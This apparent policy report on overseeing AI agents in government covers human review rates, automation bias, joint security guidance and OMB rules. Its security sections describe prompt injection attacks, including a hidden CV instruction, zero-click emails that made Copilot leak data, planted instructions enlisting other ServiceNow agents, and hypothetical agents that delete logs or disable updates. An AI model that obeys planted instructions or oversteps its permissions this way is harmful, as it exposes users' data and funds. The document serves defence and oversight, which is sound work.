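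Agents can also flag their own doubts. Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This doesn't help when an agent is confidently wrong, like the hypothetical agent that mistakenly diagnosed a busy filing day and crashed the tax agency's database.

#### Freed staff will examine the rest better

People seem to review more carefully when they face fewer, larger decisions. Claude Code users approved 97% of requests to run individual commands but rejected 39% of the plans Claude showed them before starting work, according to Anthropic. In an April 2026 article on trustworthy agents, the company argues that approving a plan moves the user's attention from single steps to the overall strategy, where people most want to use their judgement. However, users may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so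 the 39% is not a rate of caught errors. A sound plan can also still go wrong while the agent is carrying it out.

There is less evidence that agencies will use the freed time for review. In a June 2026 poll of 200 federal IT employees for Workday, which sells personnel and finance software, 27% said employees now spent more time on higher-value work because of AI, and 13% reported job cuts tied to it (Workday, *New Research*). In MeriTalk's survey, 59% expected staff to spend more time validating AI output, and 56% expected more time supervising automated workflows. Shorey (2025), in *AI and Government Workers*, surveyed state and local uses such as chatbots and automated eligibility decisions, and concluded that these tools can add to frontline workers' administrative load.

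This premise assumes that agencies will keep funding the reviewers' posts. An agency that moves ten people from routine approvals to difficult cases may get better review, but if it cuts those ten posts, the remaining staff have to handle the difficult cases.

### How many errors get through

Suppose an agent takes 5,000 actions a day and 1% of them, or 50, are wrong. If each approval takes two minutes, approving every action takes about 167 hours a day, which would require 21 full-time reviewers working without breaks.

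The agency switches to supervision by exception. Its rules flag 60% of the errors, so reviewers see 30 of them and miss the other 20. If reviewers catch 80% of the errors they see, they stop 24, and 26 get through. The result is sensitive to both percentages:

| Arrangement | Errors people see | Share they catch | Stopped | Let through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everything, careful reviewers | 50 | 80% | 40 | 10 |
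| Approve everything, reviewers as inattentive as Anthropic's testers | 50 | 14% | 7 | 43 |
| By exception, good rules | 30 | 80% | 24 | 26 |
| By exception, weak rules | 15 | 80% | 12 | 38 |

With these figures, supervision by exception stops 48% of all errors (60% × 80%). It therefore stops more errors than full approval whenever reviewers who must approve every action would catch fewer than 48% of them. An agency can't tell which approach works better unless it has measured what share of errors its reviewers catch.

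False alarms determine how much labour the change saves. If the rules also flag 5% of the 4,950 correct actions, reviewers get about 248 false alarms on top of the 30 errors. At two minutes each, one person could nearly handle all 278 cases. But a reviewer who has to open the original request and compare records might need ten minutes per case, and the agency would then need six people.

This system misses the 20 unflagged errors, so the agency also needs to audit a sample of unflagged actions. About 0.4% of these are wrong, so an auditor who checks 100 at random each day would find an error every two or three days, or eight or nine in four weeks. The audits hardly reduce the number of errors, but they give a rough estimate of how many there are and examples for writing better rules. An agency that reviews only flagged cases never sees what its rules miss and may conclude that they catch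 everything.

The calculation gives every error the same weight. If the 26 errors that get through are misfiled tickets, the arrangement works well, but it would be unacceptable if one of them stopped someone's pension. Agencies should therefore repeat the calculation for each type of action.

### What people notice when they check automated advice

The assumption that reviewers catch 80% of the errors they see is too optimistic for some kinds of work and about right for others. Experiments on *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount evidence against it, have found anything from very little bias to a great deal.

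#### Public officials and caseworkers

Dutch experiments on public decision-making found no general deference to algorithms. When a prediction of a teacher's performance contradicted other evidence, participants followed it about as readily from a human expert as from an algorithm. In one experiment with 904 people, participants were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher was from a negatively stereotyped minority, a pattern the researchers call selective adherence.

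A later experiment with 1,345 civil servants found neither pattern. It took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority falsely accused thousands of parents of fraud, partly because of a risk-scoring algorithm. The officials may therefore have been unusually wary of algorithms.

These studies used simple predictions, but Gosciak and colleagues tested advice written the way a language model would give it. They recruited 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles nonprofits who help people apply for SNAP, and gave each one 45 multiple-choice questions on the programme's rules. A control group of 31 worked alone, while the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers had written the suggestions in advance and varied the share that were correct from 53% to 100%.

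| Suggestions | Caseworkers' accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 49% |
| 53–73% correct | 57% |
| 80–93% correct | 73% |
| 96–100% correct | 76% |

The chatbot's suggestions clearly helped on average. But on the easy questions, which caseworkers without a chatbot were most likely to get right, wrong suggestions cut accuracy by two thirds because caseworkers accepted them even when they would otherwise have answered correctly.

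Caseworkers also rejected good advice. When at least 96% of the suggestions were correct, they scored 76%, about 20 points lower than if they had accepted every suggestion. On the hardest questions, caseworkers who saw only correct suggestions got 65% right. A reviewer who overrules an agent can therefore introduce an error as well as remove one, and the reviewer calculation above does not count the errors introduced.

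The caseworkers had to answer without Google or a manual, both of which a real reviewer could consult. They also worked for nonprofits that cover a dozen or more programmes, whereas a government eligibility officer usually specialises. The test therefore probably understates how much a trained official with time to look things up would catch.

#### Where people do catch errors

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with the general public on an identification task with AI advice. Both groups rejected most of the wrong advice on easy items, with cadets following it about 8% of the time and the public about 18%. The gap may come from the cadets' training or from the kind of person who gets into West Point.

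In 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency introduced software that used fixed rules to accuse claimants of fraud, often with no person involved. Some people faced penalties of up to $100,000. The state later reviewed about 62,800 of the fraud findings and concluded that 85% of those made by the software alone were wrong, compared with 44% of those in which a person had played some part.

Human involvement may not explain the whole gap, because the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways. Still, the gap suggests that even this limited involvement prevented many false accusations. With a person involved, the error rate was still 44%, too high for the system to be reliable.

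#### How to make checking work

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI-suggested labels. They corrected fewer wrong labels when a correction took extra effort, and those who viewed AI more favourably also corrected fewer. Many approval screens have the same problem, because approving takes one click and rejecting requires a written explanation.

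Showing reviewers the agent's reasoning does not reliably help them catch errors. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research showing that explanations can increase people's reliance on wrong advice, and reduce it only when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. If an agent takes a rent of $900 from a tenancy agreement, a link to the exact line is probably more useful than a paragraph of explanation. The same summary reports that people rely less on bad advice if they have to decide before they see it. Review then takes about as long as doing the work by hand, so agencies would have to reserve this method for decisions such as stopping a benefit.

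*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that reviewers know they may override the system, practise on cases known to be wrong, and face no career penalty for overriding when their employer measures throughput. Employers can easily reward throughput over accuracy. The Canada Revenue Agency's call centres, for example, gave accuracy far less weight in staff evaluations than schedules and call times.

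An agency can also measure how many errors its reviewers catch by giving them cases it knows are wrong. Airport scanners do this by adding images of weapons to real X-rays of luggage and recording whether the screener notices. A benefits office could add ten false cases a week to the approval queue and block them from taking effect. After ten weeks, it would know whether its reviewers catch closer to 80% or 14% of them.

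### How approval habits change with experience

Reviewers may become less careful as they handle more requests. In Anthropic's experiment, testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. At two minutes per action, a reviewer in the 5,000-action agency would reach 50 requests in 100 minutes.

The evidence over longer periods is more mixed. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) covers 11,429 reviews, made over about seven months of 2025, by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had proposed for public software projects. Reviewers approved 30.1% of the proposals in the earlier half of their reviews and 36.8% in the later half. When all the reviews are sorted by the reviewer's experience, approval rises from 27.9% in the first tenth to 42.4% in the last, and written comments per review fall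 by 22%.

Approvals may have risen because reviewers stopped looking closely or because the code got better. Developers updated the agents during 2025, and the researchers had no direct measure of code quality. Yu and colleagues lean towards the first explanation because the reviewers whose approvals rose most also cut their comments most. That is suggestive, but better code would also need fewer comments. The change is also modest. A follow-up, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), puts it at a quarter of a standard deviation, and a reviewer who approves 42% of proposals still does not approve most of them.

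Reviewing code for a public project differs from approving an agent's commands during one's own work. In that setting, experienced users often stop approving individual actions altogether. New users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions behind them did so in more than 40%, Anthropic reported in February 2026. Yet the experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is one stretch of work between the user's messages.)

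Anthropic sees this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in, which is plausible. But in a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, so a higher interruption rate doesn't show that users stop a larger share of dangerous actions. Developers are also well placed to supervise this way because they can read the code and see at once whether it runs, while a clerk watching an agent update 300 benefit records has no equally quick check.

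### Rules that agencies say they have

Federal IT staff are confident about oversight, but fewer report the rules that it would require.

| Survey | What respondents reported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| MeriTalk and ICF (100 people) | Prepared on security and oversight | 94% |
| | Have defined rules for human review or escalation | 35% |
| | Have clarified who decides and who is accountable | 34% |
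| Market Connections for ServiceNow (more than 200) | Have documented escalation policies | 84% |
| | Have documented "kill switch" procedures for stopping an agent | 29% |
| Market Connections for Workday (200) | Require formal human review of AI outputs before action | 32% |

At least 59 of MeriTalk's 100 respondents called their organisation prepared although it had not defined when a person reviews a case or takes it over. Some of these organisations may not need such rules yet because they have no agents in use. But 45 of the 100 respondents' organisations had an agent in production, and at least ten of those had no defined rules.

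Government Executive's 84% for escalation policies and MeriTalk's 35% probably differ because the questions measured different things. Nearly every IT department has a policy for passing serious incidents to a manager, and a respondent could count that as an escalation policy for agents, even though it wouldn't specify which benefit claims an agent should hand over.

The 32% in Workday's poll is also far below the 79% who told Market Connections that their agencies required approval of every action involving the most critical data, but Workday asked about AI outputs in general, most of which are less sensitive. For low- and moderate-risk data, more than 90% of the respondents in the ServiceNow survey favoured periodic check-ins over direct involvement. Federal managers seem to accept that humans will step in only in exceptional cases for most work, but many have not yet defined those cases.

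### What the joint guidance asks for, and what it would cost

The guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its five partner agencies is stricter than most of these policies. Besides limiting agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, it tells organisations to increase the agents' autonomy in stages, using continuous evaluation to decide when to extend or withdraw it. A person must approve high-impact actions, such as resetting systems or deleting critical records, in advance. The guidance also tells organisations to put resilience, reversibility and risk containment ahead of efficiency until standards mature.

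Requiring approval for high-impact actions makes sense even if agents get only low-risk tasks, because an agent can take a drastic step to complete a low-risk task. For example, an agent asked to free up disk space might delete old case files. The agencies want controls that stop an agent from moving into riskier work on its own.

The guidance gives no cost figures, but the 5,000-action agency allows a rough estimate of the staffing:

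| Stage | What people review | Full-time reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction | All 5,000 actions, two minutes each | 21 |
| Later operation | 278 flagged cases, ten minutes each | 6 |
| | 100 other high-impact actions, ten minutes each | 2 |
| | 100 random unflagged actions, ten minutes each | 2 |

After the introductory stage, the agency needs ten reviewers in total, about half as many as during it. Whether the agent is worth having depends on how long the work used to take. If staff spent five minutes on each action, the agency needed 52 people, so the agent saves 31 posts even in the introductory stage. If they spent two minutes, checking the agent takes as long as doing the work, and the agency gains nothing until it can safely review less. The agency is then under pressure to end the introductory stage early, so it should decide beforehand what error rate would justify reducing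 review.

Reversibility also costs money, because organizations have to keep old versions, test that they can be restored, and store logs that the agencies describe as large, repetitive and hard to extract useful signals from. For some tasks, the cheapest way to comply is not to use an agent. The guidance suggests considering whether to reduce or eliminate a low-value process before automating it.

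Approval outside office hours is especially expensive. An agent that repairs servers is most useful at night, when nobody is there to approve a reset. Keeping one reviewer on duty around the clock takes about five full-time employees, including cover for holidays and sick leave. A smaller agency could limit the agent to reversible steps at night, such as moving traffic to a spare server, and leave the reset for the morning.

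## How attackers can misuse an agent's permissions

Human review mainly guards against an agent's own mistakes, but outsiders can also manipulate an agent into doing harm. A criminal who wanted to redirect an agency's payments previously had to steal a login, exploit a software flaw or deceive an employee. An agent adds another route because it reads emails, tickets, bids and web pages that outsiders write, and it has permissions they lack. If the wording of an email can change the agent's next tool call, anyone who can email the agent can try to use its permissions without having an account.

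Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI security, uses "lethal trifecta" for systems that combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and a way to send data out. A customer support agent usually has all three, since it looks up records, reads messages from strangers and writes replies. If an agent can change things, exposure to untrusted text is dangerous even without the other two. For example, a payment agent that reads suppliers' invoices could pay a thief without revealing any private data.

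### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

Prompt injection is text planted in material an agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction. The Record, a cyber security news site, gives the example of a CV with a hidden line telling the reader to approve the candidate for interview. A model screening CVs might obey that line because it receives the recruiter's instructions and the CV as one stretch of text. Training teaches the model to give the instructions more weight, but nothing in the model enforces a boundary between them and the CV.

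A confused deputy is a trusted program that someone with fewer permissions induces to act for them. Suppose a junior employee cannot edit the director's calendar, but the office's booking agent can edit everyone's. He asks the agent to move the director's three o'clock meeting so that he can have the room, and it does. The agent's mistake was to rely on its own permissions instead of checking his. He hid nothing, and the agent understood his request.

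### Five classes of risk

The joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners sorts the risks of agents into five classes:

| Class | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | The agent can do more than its task needs | A calendar bot can read every meeting, not only its user's |
| Design and configuration | The organisation set the system up insecurely | Software checks permissions once, at start-up |
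| Behaviour | The agent pursues its goal in an unintended way, or someone manipulates it | An agent disables updates to avoid restarts |
| Structure | Connected agents and tools pass on faults or attacks | Someone publishes a malicious tool under a familiar name |
| Accountability | Nobody can work out why an action happened | Several agents each log only part of a payment |

The classes overlap. The US National Security Agency, which helped write the guidance, sums up the privilege class as excess permissions that make a single break-in worse (NSA, 2026). The main examples in the design and behaviour classes also involve excess permissions that make a break-in worse.

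### Three scenarios from the guidance

The agencies illustrate each class with a hypothetical scenario. Three of the scenarios concern procurement, customer support and IT management.

In the procurement scenario, an organisation lets an agent approve purchases and write to suppliers. To avoid delays, it gives the agent broad access to the financial systems, email and contract files, and reviews those permissions only when it installs the agent. An intruder then takes over a minor tool that the agent uses. Through the tool, the intruder can use all of the agent's permissions to alter contracts and approve payments. No alarm goes off, because the logs record permitted actions by a trusted agent.

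The missing control was least privilege. With separate accounts for contracts and payments, the intruder would have needed a second break-in to move money. Reviewing the permissions after a few months might also have helped, since an agent often keeps access it needed only for an early version of its job.

In the second scenario, a support agent sorts customers' tickets and looks up their accounts. The organisation adds another company's scheduling component without examining its permissions, and gives the component broad access at start-up. When an intruder takes over the component, the agent still relies on stored permission decisions and makes sensitive account changes that should have required a new check. The intruder then moves to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds.

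This organisation did not check permissions at each action. If it had, a central service would have decided every time whether this component could change this customer's account. Barriers between the agents would have limited the damage, but the intruder could still have changed accounts through the first agent.

In the third scenario, the update agent deletes firewall logs for a malicious insider who has no right to request it. The insider includes the deletion in a routine request to install a security patch on all devices. The agent has write access to the whole file system, so it does both.

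The agencies classify this case as a behaviour risk, though the fault lies in the agent's permissions, since the agent did what it was told. Nothing checked whether the person asking was entitled to delete logs, which makes the agent a confused deputy. The agencies recommend storing logs where the agent cannot edit them, which would have protected them even without that check. They also want a person to approve any request to delete logs before the agent carries it out.

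### Flaws in products that governments buy

Researchers have found similar weaknesses in real products from Microsoft, Salesforce and ServiceNow, three companies that sell to governments. The companies have fixed most of these weaknesses, and no victims are publicly known.

#### Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions by searching the user's email and files. In January 2025 the security company Aim Security reported a flaw, EchoLeak, that could have let an outsider's email cause Copilot to send out private data without the user clicking on anything. Microsoft rated it 9.3 out of 10 for severity and fixed it on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install. Microsoft said that no customers were affected and that it had no evidence of exploitation, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft Copilot targeted in first “zero-click” attack on an AI agent*. A June 2025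 CISA assessment, included in GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), also lists no exploitation.

Similar flaws kept appearing. *SearchLeak Flaw Exposed Sensitive Data in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (Underhill, 2026) describes one from June 2026 that could have exposed data after a single click. The data included company files and authentication codes, according to *Attackers tricked Copilot into leaking sensitive data through Bing* (Okemwa, 2026). That article attributes the discovery to security researchers, although its headline refers to attackers.

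In December 2026 the team behind EchoLeak, now at Cato Networks, published three more Copilot flaws under the name ReLeak. As with EchoLeak, an attacker could send an email that, without a click from the employee, made Copilot disclose any emails, documents or financial information the employee was allowed to open. Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that Microsoft's filter for planted instructions did not stop the attacks. Cato knew of no affected customers.

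The researchers reported the three flaws between 29 July and 20 August, according to Punto Informatico's *ReLeak*, and Microsoft patched them between 17 September and 15 November. The last patch came 12 to 16 weeks after the flaw was reported. Each flaw used a different route to get data out, including a code-running tool that Microsoft had meant to cut off from the internet. Blocking one route does not stop Copilot from following the instructions in the email, so every new feature that can connect to outside systems may create another. Cato sells security products and has an interest in stressing this risk, but three new routes in one year support its argument.

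#### Salesforce Agentforce

Agentforce is Salesforce's platform for building agents, many of which handle customer records. In July 2025 Noma Security, another security company, reported a flaw called ForcedLeak that could have exposed those records. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* gives its severity as 9.4. An agent could follow instructions in text that a stranger had submitted. Salesforce's list of trusted web addresses also included an expired one, which an attacker could have taken over to receive the data.

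Salesforce secured the address and, on 8 September, began to block agents from sending output to untrusted addresses. According to the dates in ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection*, the block began six weeks after the flaw was reported. In an alert quoted by The Hacker News (2025), the company described the block as protection "after a successful prompt injection", which suggests it expected some injections to keep working. Salesforce declined to tell The Register (2025) whether anyone had abused the flaw.

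#### ServiceNow

One of ServiceNow's two separate problems was a conventional security flaw that let a person without an account impersonate a user and do whatever that user was allowed to do. AppOmni, a security company, found it in October 2025, and on 30 October ServiceNow fixed most of the systems it hosts. ServiceNow made the flaw public in January 2026 and said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited it before the fix, according to CyberScoop's *ServiceNow patches critical AI platform flaw that could allow user impersonation*. Customers who run the software on their own servers had to install the patch themselves.

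The other problem came from default settings, which grouped agents into teams and let them find one another. AppOmni showed that a user with few permissions could leave instructions in a data field. An agent working for a user with more permissions might later read them and enlist other agents to open or change restricted records. The product's protection against prompt injection was on during the test and did not prevent this. ServiceNow said the behaviour was intentional and clarified its documentation, so customers have to change the settings themselves.

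#### How much "no evidence" is worth

A company that finds no evidence of exploitation may still have missed it. In the Copilot and Agentforce flaws, the product itself would have sent out the data using its legitimate access, so the record of a theft could look much like a record of normal use. But researchers found these flaws by looking for them, and criminals may not have found them first. An agency can collect better evidence by recording which outside text an assistant had read before each request to an external address.

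### Defences and what gets past them

The guidance recommends dozens of measures. Five matter most for the scenarios and flaws above:

| Control | What it limits | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| A separate identity for each agent | Intruders posing as an agent, and confusion over which agent acted | A manipulated agent, which signs in under its real identity |
| Least privilege | What an intruder can reach through the agent | Misuse of the permissions the task needs |
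| A permission check at each action | Outdated permissions, and requests from people without authority | Actions the user may take but did not ask for |
| Keeping outside text away from powerful tools | Planted instructions | False facts in the same text |
| Logs the agent cannot edit | An intruder's ability to hide what happened | The harmful action itself |

The agencies want each agent to have its own cryptographic keys and an entry in a register, and they want systems to refuse any agent that isn't listed. If ten agents share one account, staff who suspect one have to shut down all ten. The agencies also recommend temporary credentials that expire when a job is finished, so a stolen key soon stops working.

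Copilot's flaws show the limits of checking permissions. The employee was entitled to open every file that the attacker could have obtained, so a permission check would have approved every request, even if the employee had not wanted to open the files.

The fourth control deals with that gap more directly. The guidance suggests giving agents separate roles, such as "Reader" and "Actuator". For example, an agency could have one model, without access to any tools, read invoices and return a supplier number, an order number and an amount. Ordinary software rejects anything else. A second component sees only these three fields and pays into the supplier's bank account already on file. A hidden request in the invoice to use a different account would have no effect, because there is no field for an account. The fraudster could still inflate the amount, so the software also has to check the amount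 against the order.

This works for tasks that fit into a form, but a support agent answering a two-page complaint has to read all of it and may need to look up the customer's record in the same conversation. Microsoft has developed a more flexible approach called FIDES, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. It uses information-flow control, which labels data by origin and applies fixed rules to what the agent may do with it. A rule might block any payment if the recipient's details came from an outside email. The rule applies however persuasive the email is, but it also blocks payments to a genuine supplier who has changed banks, which a person then has to handle.

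### What attack tests have found

Developers also try to make the model resist planted instructions, or add filters that look for them. Success rates in tests of these defences range from zero to 99%, mostly because the tests differ in who attacks, how often and with what goal.

*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, describes the hardest recent test. It uses 100 scenarios in which a model doing a task for a user, such as booking a tutoring session, reads a tool's reply that contains planted text. An attack succeeds if the model's next step is a particular tool call unrelated to the user's task, with every detail correct. Sixteen AI agents worked on each attack, shared notes on what had failed, and had up to 320 attempts in total. The researchers switched off all defences outside the models.

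Gemini 4 Argon, Google's newest model in the test, resisted the attacks in 66 of the 100 scenarios. Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted in ten, and each of three open-weight models, which anyone can download, resisted in one. The results also depended on the attacker's skill. Over the first 150 attempts, Argon resisted in all 100 scenarios when weaker Gemini models ran the attack, but in 87 when Argon itself was the attacker.

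Google tested its own products, and they compared favorably with its competitors'. The planted requests were harmless, so a model might have refused a more obviously dangerous one. The researchers chose harmless requests because a series of innocent-looking steps can add up to an attack.

An agency that runs an open-weight model on its own servers, so that no supplier can cut it off, should take the 1% seriously. It may need to limit its agents' permissions more strictly than an agency that uses a more resistant model.

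#### Adding defences

Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *INFUSE*, compared several defences on the same attacks. They gave 19 models realistic computer tasks, such as fixing a program or setting up a server, and planted instructions in the files and messages that the agents would come across. Without defences, 19.6% of the attacks succeeded on average. The researchers then tried the defences with five models on a subset of tasks where attacks worked especially well:

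| Defence | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 58.2% |
| Explicit instructions to ignore planted commands | 14.3% |
| Labels marking where each piece of text came from | 25.7% |
| Rephrasing outside text before the agent reads it | 41.9% |
| Separate models that screen the text | about 44% |

A few sentences of instructions worked far better than the specialised screening models. With the instructions, one model completed many more tasks, but another's completion rate fell by 17 percentage points. The attacks did not adapt to the defences, whereas an attacker who knew the instructions could try to write text that gets around them. Many of the models were also old by late 2026.

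Filters did better in *Will the User Ever Know?* (2026), where a detector reduced the success rate of one attack on the model Qwen3-235B from 55% to 12%. Users often could not see the attacks that got through, so they cannot be relied on to catch what a detector misses.

Developers report much lower attack success rates for recent models. In May 2026, VentureBeat reported that in Anthropic's tests of a browser agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, attackers succeeded in 31.5% of attempts without safeguards and 0.5% with them. Two months later, no attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. If the true rate were 2% per scenario, a test of that size would still find no successful attacks about one time in fourteen.

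Security test results for one kind of work do not carry over to another. In February 2026 the older Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attack attempts in a coding test. When it operated a computer through the screen, attacks succeeded within 200 attempts in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them, VentureBeat reported. A buyer should therefore ask for test results on the material its own agent will read.

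#### Why the number of attempts matters

A low success rate per attempt offers less protection if attackers can keep trying. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes results from another test, in which attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% of the time with 15. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 20% of the time with 15 attempts.

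If each attempt had an independent 0.2% chance of success, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed 3.0% of the time, slightly above the measured 2.0%. For a thousand emails, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.998^1000, or about 86%. The real figure is probably lower because every attempt fails on some tasks, but one sender can easily send a thousand emails to a public inbox. Limits on repeated messages and alerts for blocked attempts therefore help even when the model is very resistant.

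*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made more than 271,000 attempts to attack 13 models. Every model was vulnerable, with attack success rates ranging from 0.5% to 8.5%. Kurakin and colleagues point out that recent Gemini models resist more than 99% of the attacks saved from that competition, but their own new attacks still beat the strongest Gemini model in a third of scenarios. A good score against known attacks is therefore weak evidence that a model will resist new ones.

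### Is established security practice enough?

The joint guidance treats agent security as part of ordinary cyber security. The agencies argue that AI systems are IT systems and that organisations should protect them with proven methods such as access control, several layers of defence and continuous monitoring. Much of the evidence supports this view. In the procurement and support scenarios, the intruder first takes over a connected tool, a type of attack that security teams have dealt with for decades. ServiceNow's impersonation flaw could have occurred in software without AI. Salesforce stopped the Agentforce leak with a list of permitted addresses, an equally old technique.

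In December 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) compared prompt injection with SQL injection, in which attackers type database commands into a web form. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the form's contents separately, so that whatever a visitor types as a name is treated only as a name. Language models do not separate commands from data in this way. Developers use filters and training to try to impose the distinction, but the NCSC describes the model as "a technology that inherently does not distinguish between the two" and calls it an "inherently confusable deputy".

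Organisations let employees use email even though some fall for fraudulent messages. Agents carry an additional risk because every copy of a model has the same weaknesses, whereas employees differ from one another. An attacker can often rent the same model, practise on it in private to find text that works, and then use that text against every agency that runs the model. As success rates fall, attackers need more attempts, but they can still succeed. According to The Decoder, OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

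The two positions are closer than they sound, since the NCSC helped write the joint guidance and itself advises reducing both the likelihood of an attack and the damage it can do. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*, an NCSC expert wrote that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model. Established practice can contain an agent that follows the wrong instructions, provided the organisation assumes that this will sometimes happen.

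Least privilege works less well when the agent's proper task is also what the attacker wants. It hardly restricts an agent that changes bank details for people who write in, because the agent has to keep that permission to do its job. An agency can assess this risk before buying an agent by supposing that an attacker chooses the agent's next tool call and listing the worst possible results. The worst result is a badly sorted queue if the agent only sorts tickets, but a stolen pension if it changes bank details. In the second case, the agency needs an identity check that the agent cannot skip, or an employee who calls the pensioner back on the number already on file.

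## Who answers for what an agent does

When an agent stops the wrong person's pension, an investigator wants to know what caused the error, a court may have to decide who is legally responsible, and the pensioner wants her money back. Solving one problem does not solve the others. An agency can restart a payment without learning why it stopped, and it can be liable for a fault in software that an outside company wrote.

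### One stopped pension, four agents

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that when several agents share a job such as approving payments, it can be hard to tell which one caused an error. Suppose a hospital reports the death of Rosa Lopez, born in 1948, to a pension office that pays two women with that name and birth year.

1. The intake agent copies the name and year from the report but leaves out the full date of birth.
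2. The records agent finds both women and passes on the number of the first.
3. The eligibility agent applies the rule that pensions end at death, and requests a stop.
4. The payment agent stops the pension and writes to the estate.

The woman whose pension stopped is alive, but the cause of the error is hard to find because every log looks normal. The records agent logged the number it chose but not the other match, and the later agents logged valid requests from agents they trusted. Rerunning the case may produce a different result. Even a complete log would show several causes, since the intake agent dropped a detail, the records agent guessed instead of escalating, and the designers let one unconfirmed report stop a pension.

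The office may blame the contractor that built the agents. The contractor may blame the model's supplier, which tells customers in its terms to check the output. An official may also have approved that day's 300 stops with one click. The office owes Mrs Lopez her pension whichever component failed, so none of this should matter to her, but it matters to the office if it wants someone else to bear the cost.

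Correcting the error may be the hardest part for her. The support line's agent finds a record marked "deceased" and will discuss it only with an executor. The appeal form requires a reference number from a letter she never received. If she reaches an employee, he may restart the payment but leave the death on her record, so the next monthly run stops it again.

Correcting her case would not help anyone else. If the office receives 100,000 death reports a year and its agents pick the wrong person in one of every 2,000, then 50 living people lose their pensions each year. The office can find those who have not complained only if it knows what caused the errors. If the cause was reports that matched two records, for example, it could search for every such report.

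### The US rules for high-impact AI

The main US federal rules are in memorandum M-25-21, which OMB issued in April 2025. They apply to AI whose output is "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on matters such as civil rights, access to government services, safety or critical infrastructure. OMB also lists uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including deciding whether someone stays eligible for a benefit, controlling access to the IT systems through which people claim benefits, and performing safety-critical functions of infrastructure.

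Agencies must do seven things for each high-impact use:

- Test the system before deployment.
- Write an impact assessment. A colleague who did not help develop the system reviews it, and a named official signs to accept the risk.
- Monitor the system for harm and for changes in performance.
- Train the staff who operate it.
- Provide suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe.
- Give affected people timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate".
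- Let users and the public give feedback, where appropriate.

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document these practices, and had to stop using any high-impact AI that did not comply. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice that would increase risk overall or unacceptably impede critical operations, but the agency has to publish a summary of the waiver. Small, time-limited pilots are exempt if the officer certifies them, and the intelligence agencies are exempt altogether.

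The signature at least identifies an official inside the agency who answers for the risk. But none of the seven practices requires the agency to tell Mrs Lopez that AI was involved. She may need to know that to challenge the decision effectively. The Biden administration's earlier memorandum, M-24-10, required agencies to notify people of adverse decisions that resulted from AI.

OMB's definition of AI also excludes scripted automation. A script that matched death reports by name and birth year would make the same mistake as the agents, but the seven practices would not apply to it.

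Older law covers part of this gap, and it applies whether a clerk, a script or an agent stops a benefit payment. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that agencies must give welfare recipients notice and a hearing before ending their payments. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), it allowed disability payments to stop before a full hearing, partly because recipients could respond in writing first.

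### What "a principal basis" leaves out

If an agent recommends stopping a pension and a clerk clicks "approve", the agency might argue that the clerk's judgement was the basis for the decision and that the agent only assisted. OMB partly blocks this argument by stating that AI can be high-impact with or without human oversight. In a footnote, however, it adds that AI can be part of a high-impact process without being high-impact itself, if its output does not actually serve as a principal basis for the decision. The agency decides whether the output serves as such a basis, and it avoids seven obligations if it concludes that the clerk relies little on the agent.

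Agencies judged that 110 uses in the 2025 inventory were not high-impact, although each fell into a category presumed to be high-impact. Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings told FedScoop that many agencies cited the "principal basis" wording in the definition of high-impact as their reason. She called the definition "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, said the wording could confuse some officials and give others a loophole.

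The inventory lists 445 high-impact uses and 110 exempted ones, so agencies exempted about one in five of these uses. This share does not show how many exemptions were wrong. Brookings also matched uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories. Of those that agencies had classed as affecting rights or safety in 2024, 175 became high-impact and 32 lost their special status. Nine of the 32 were law enforcement uses at the Department of Justice. Agencies justified more than half of the 32 changes by saying that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision.

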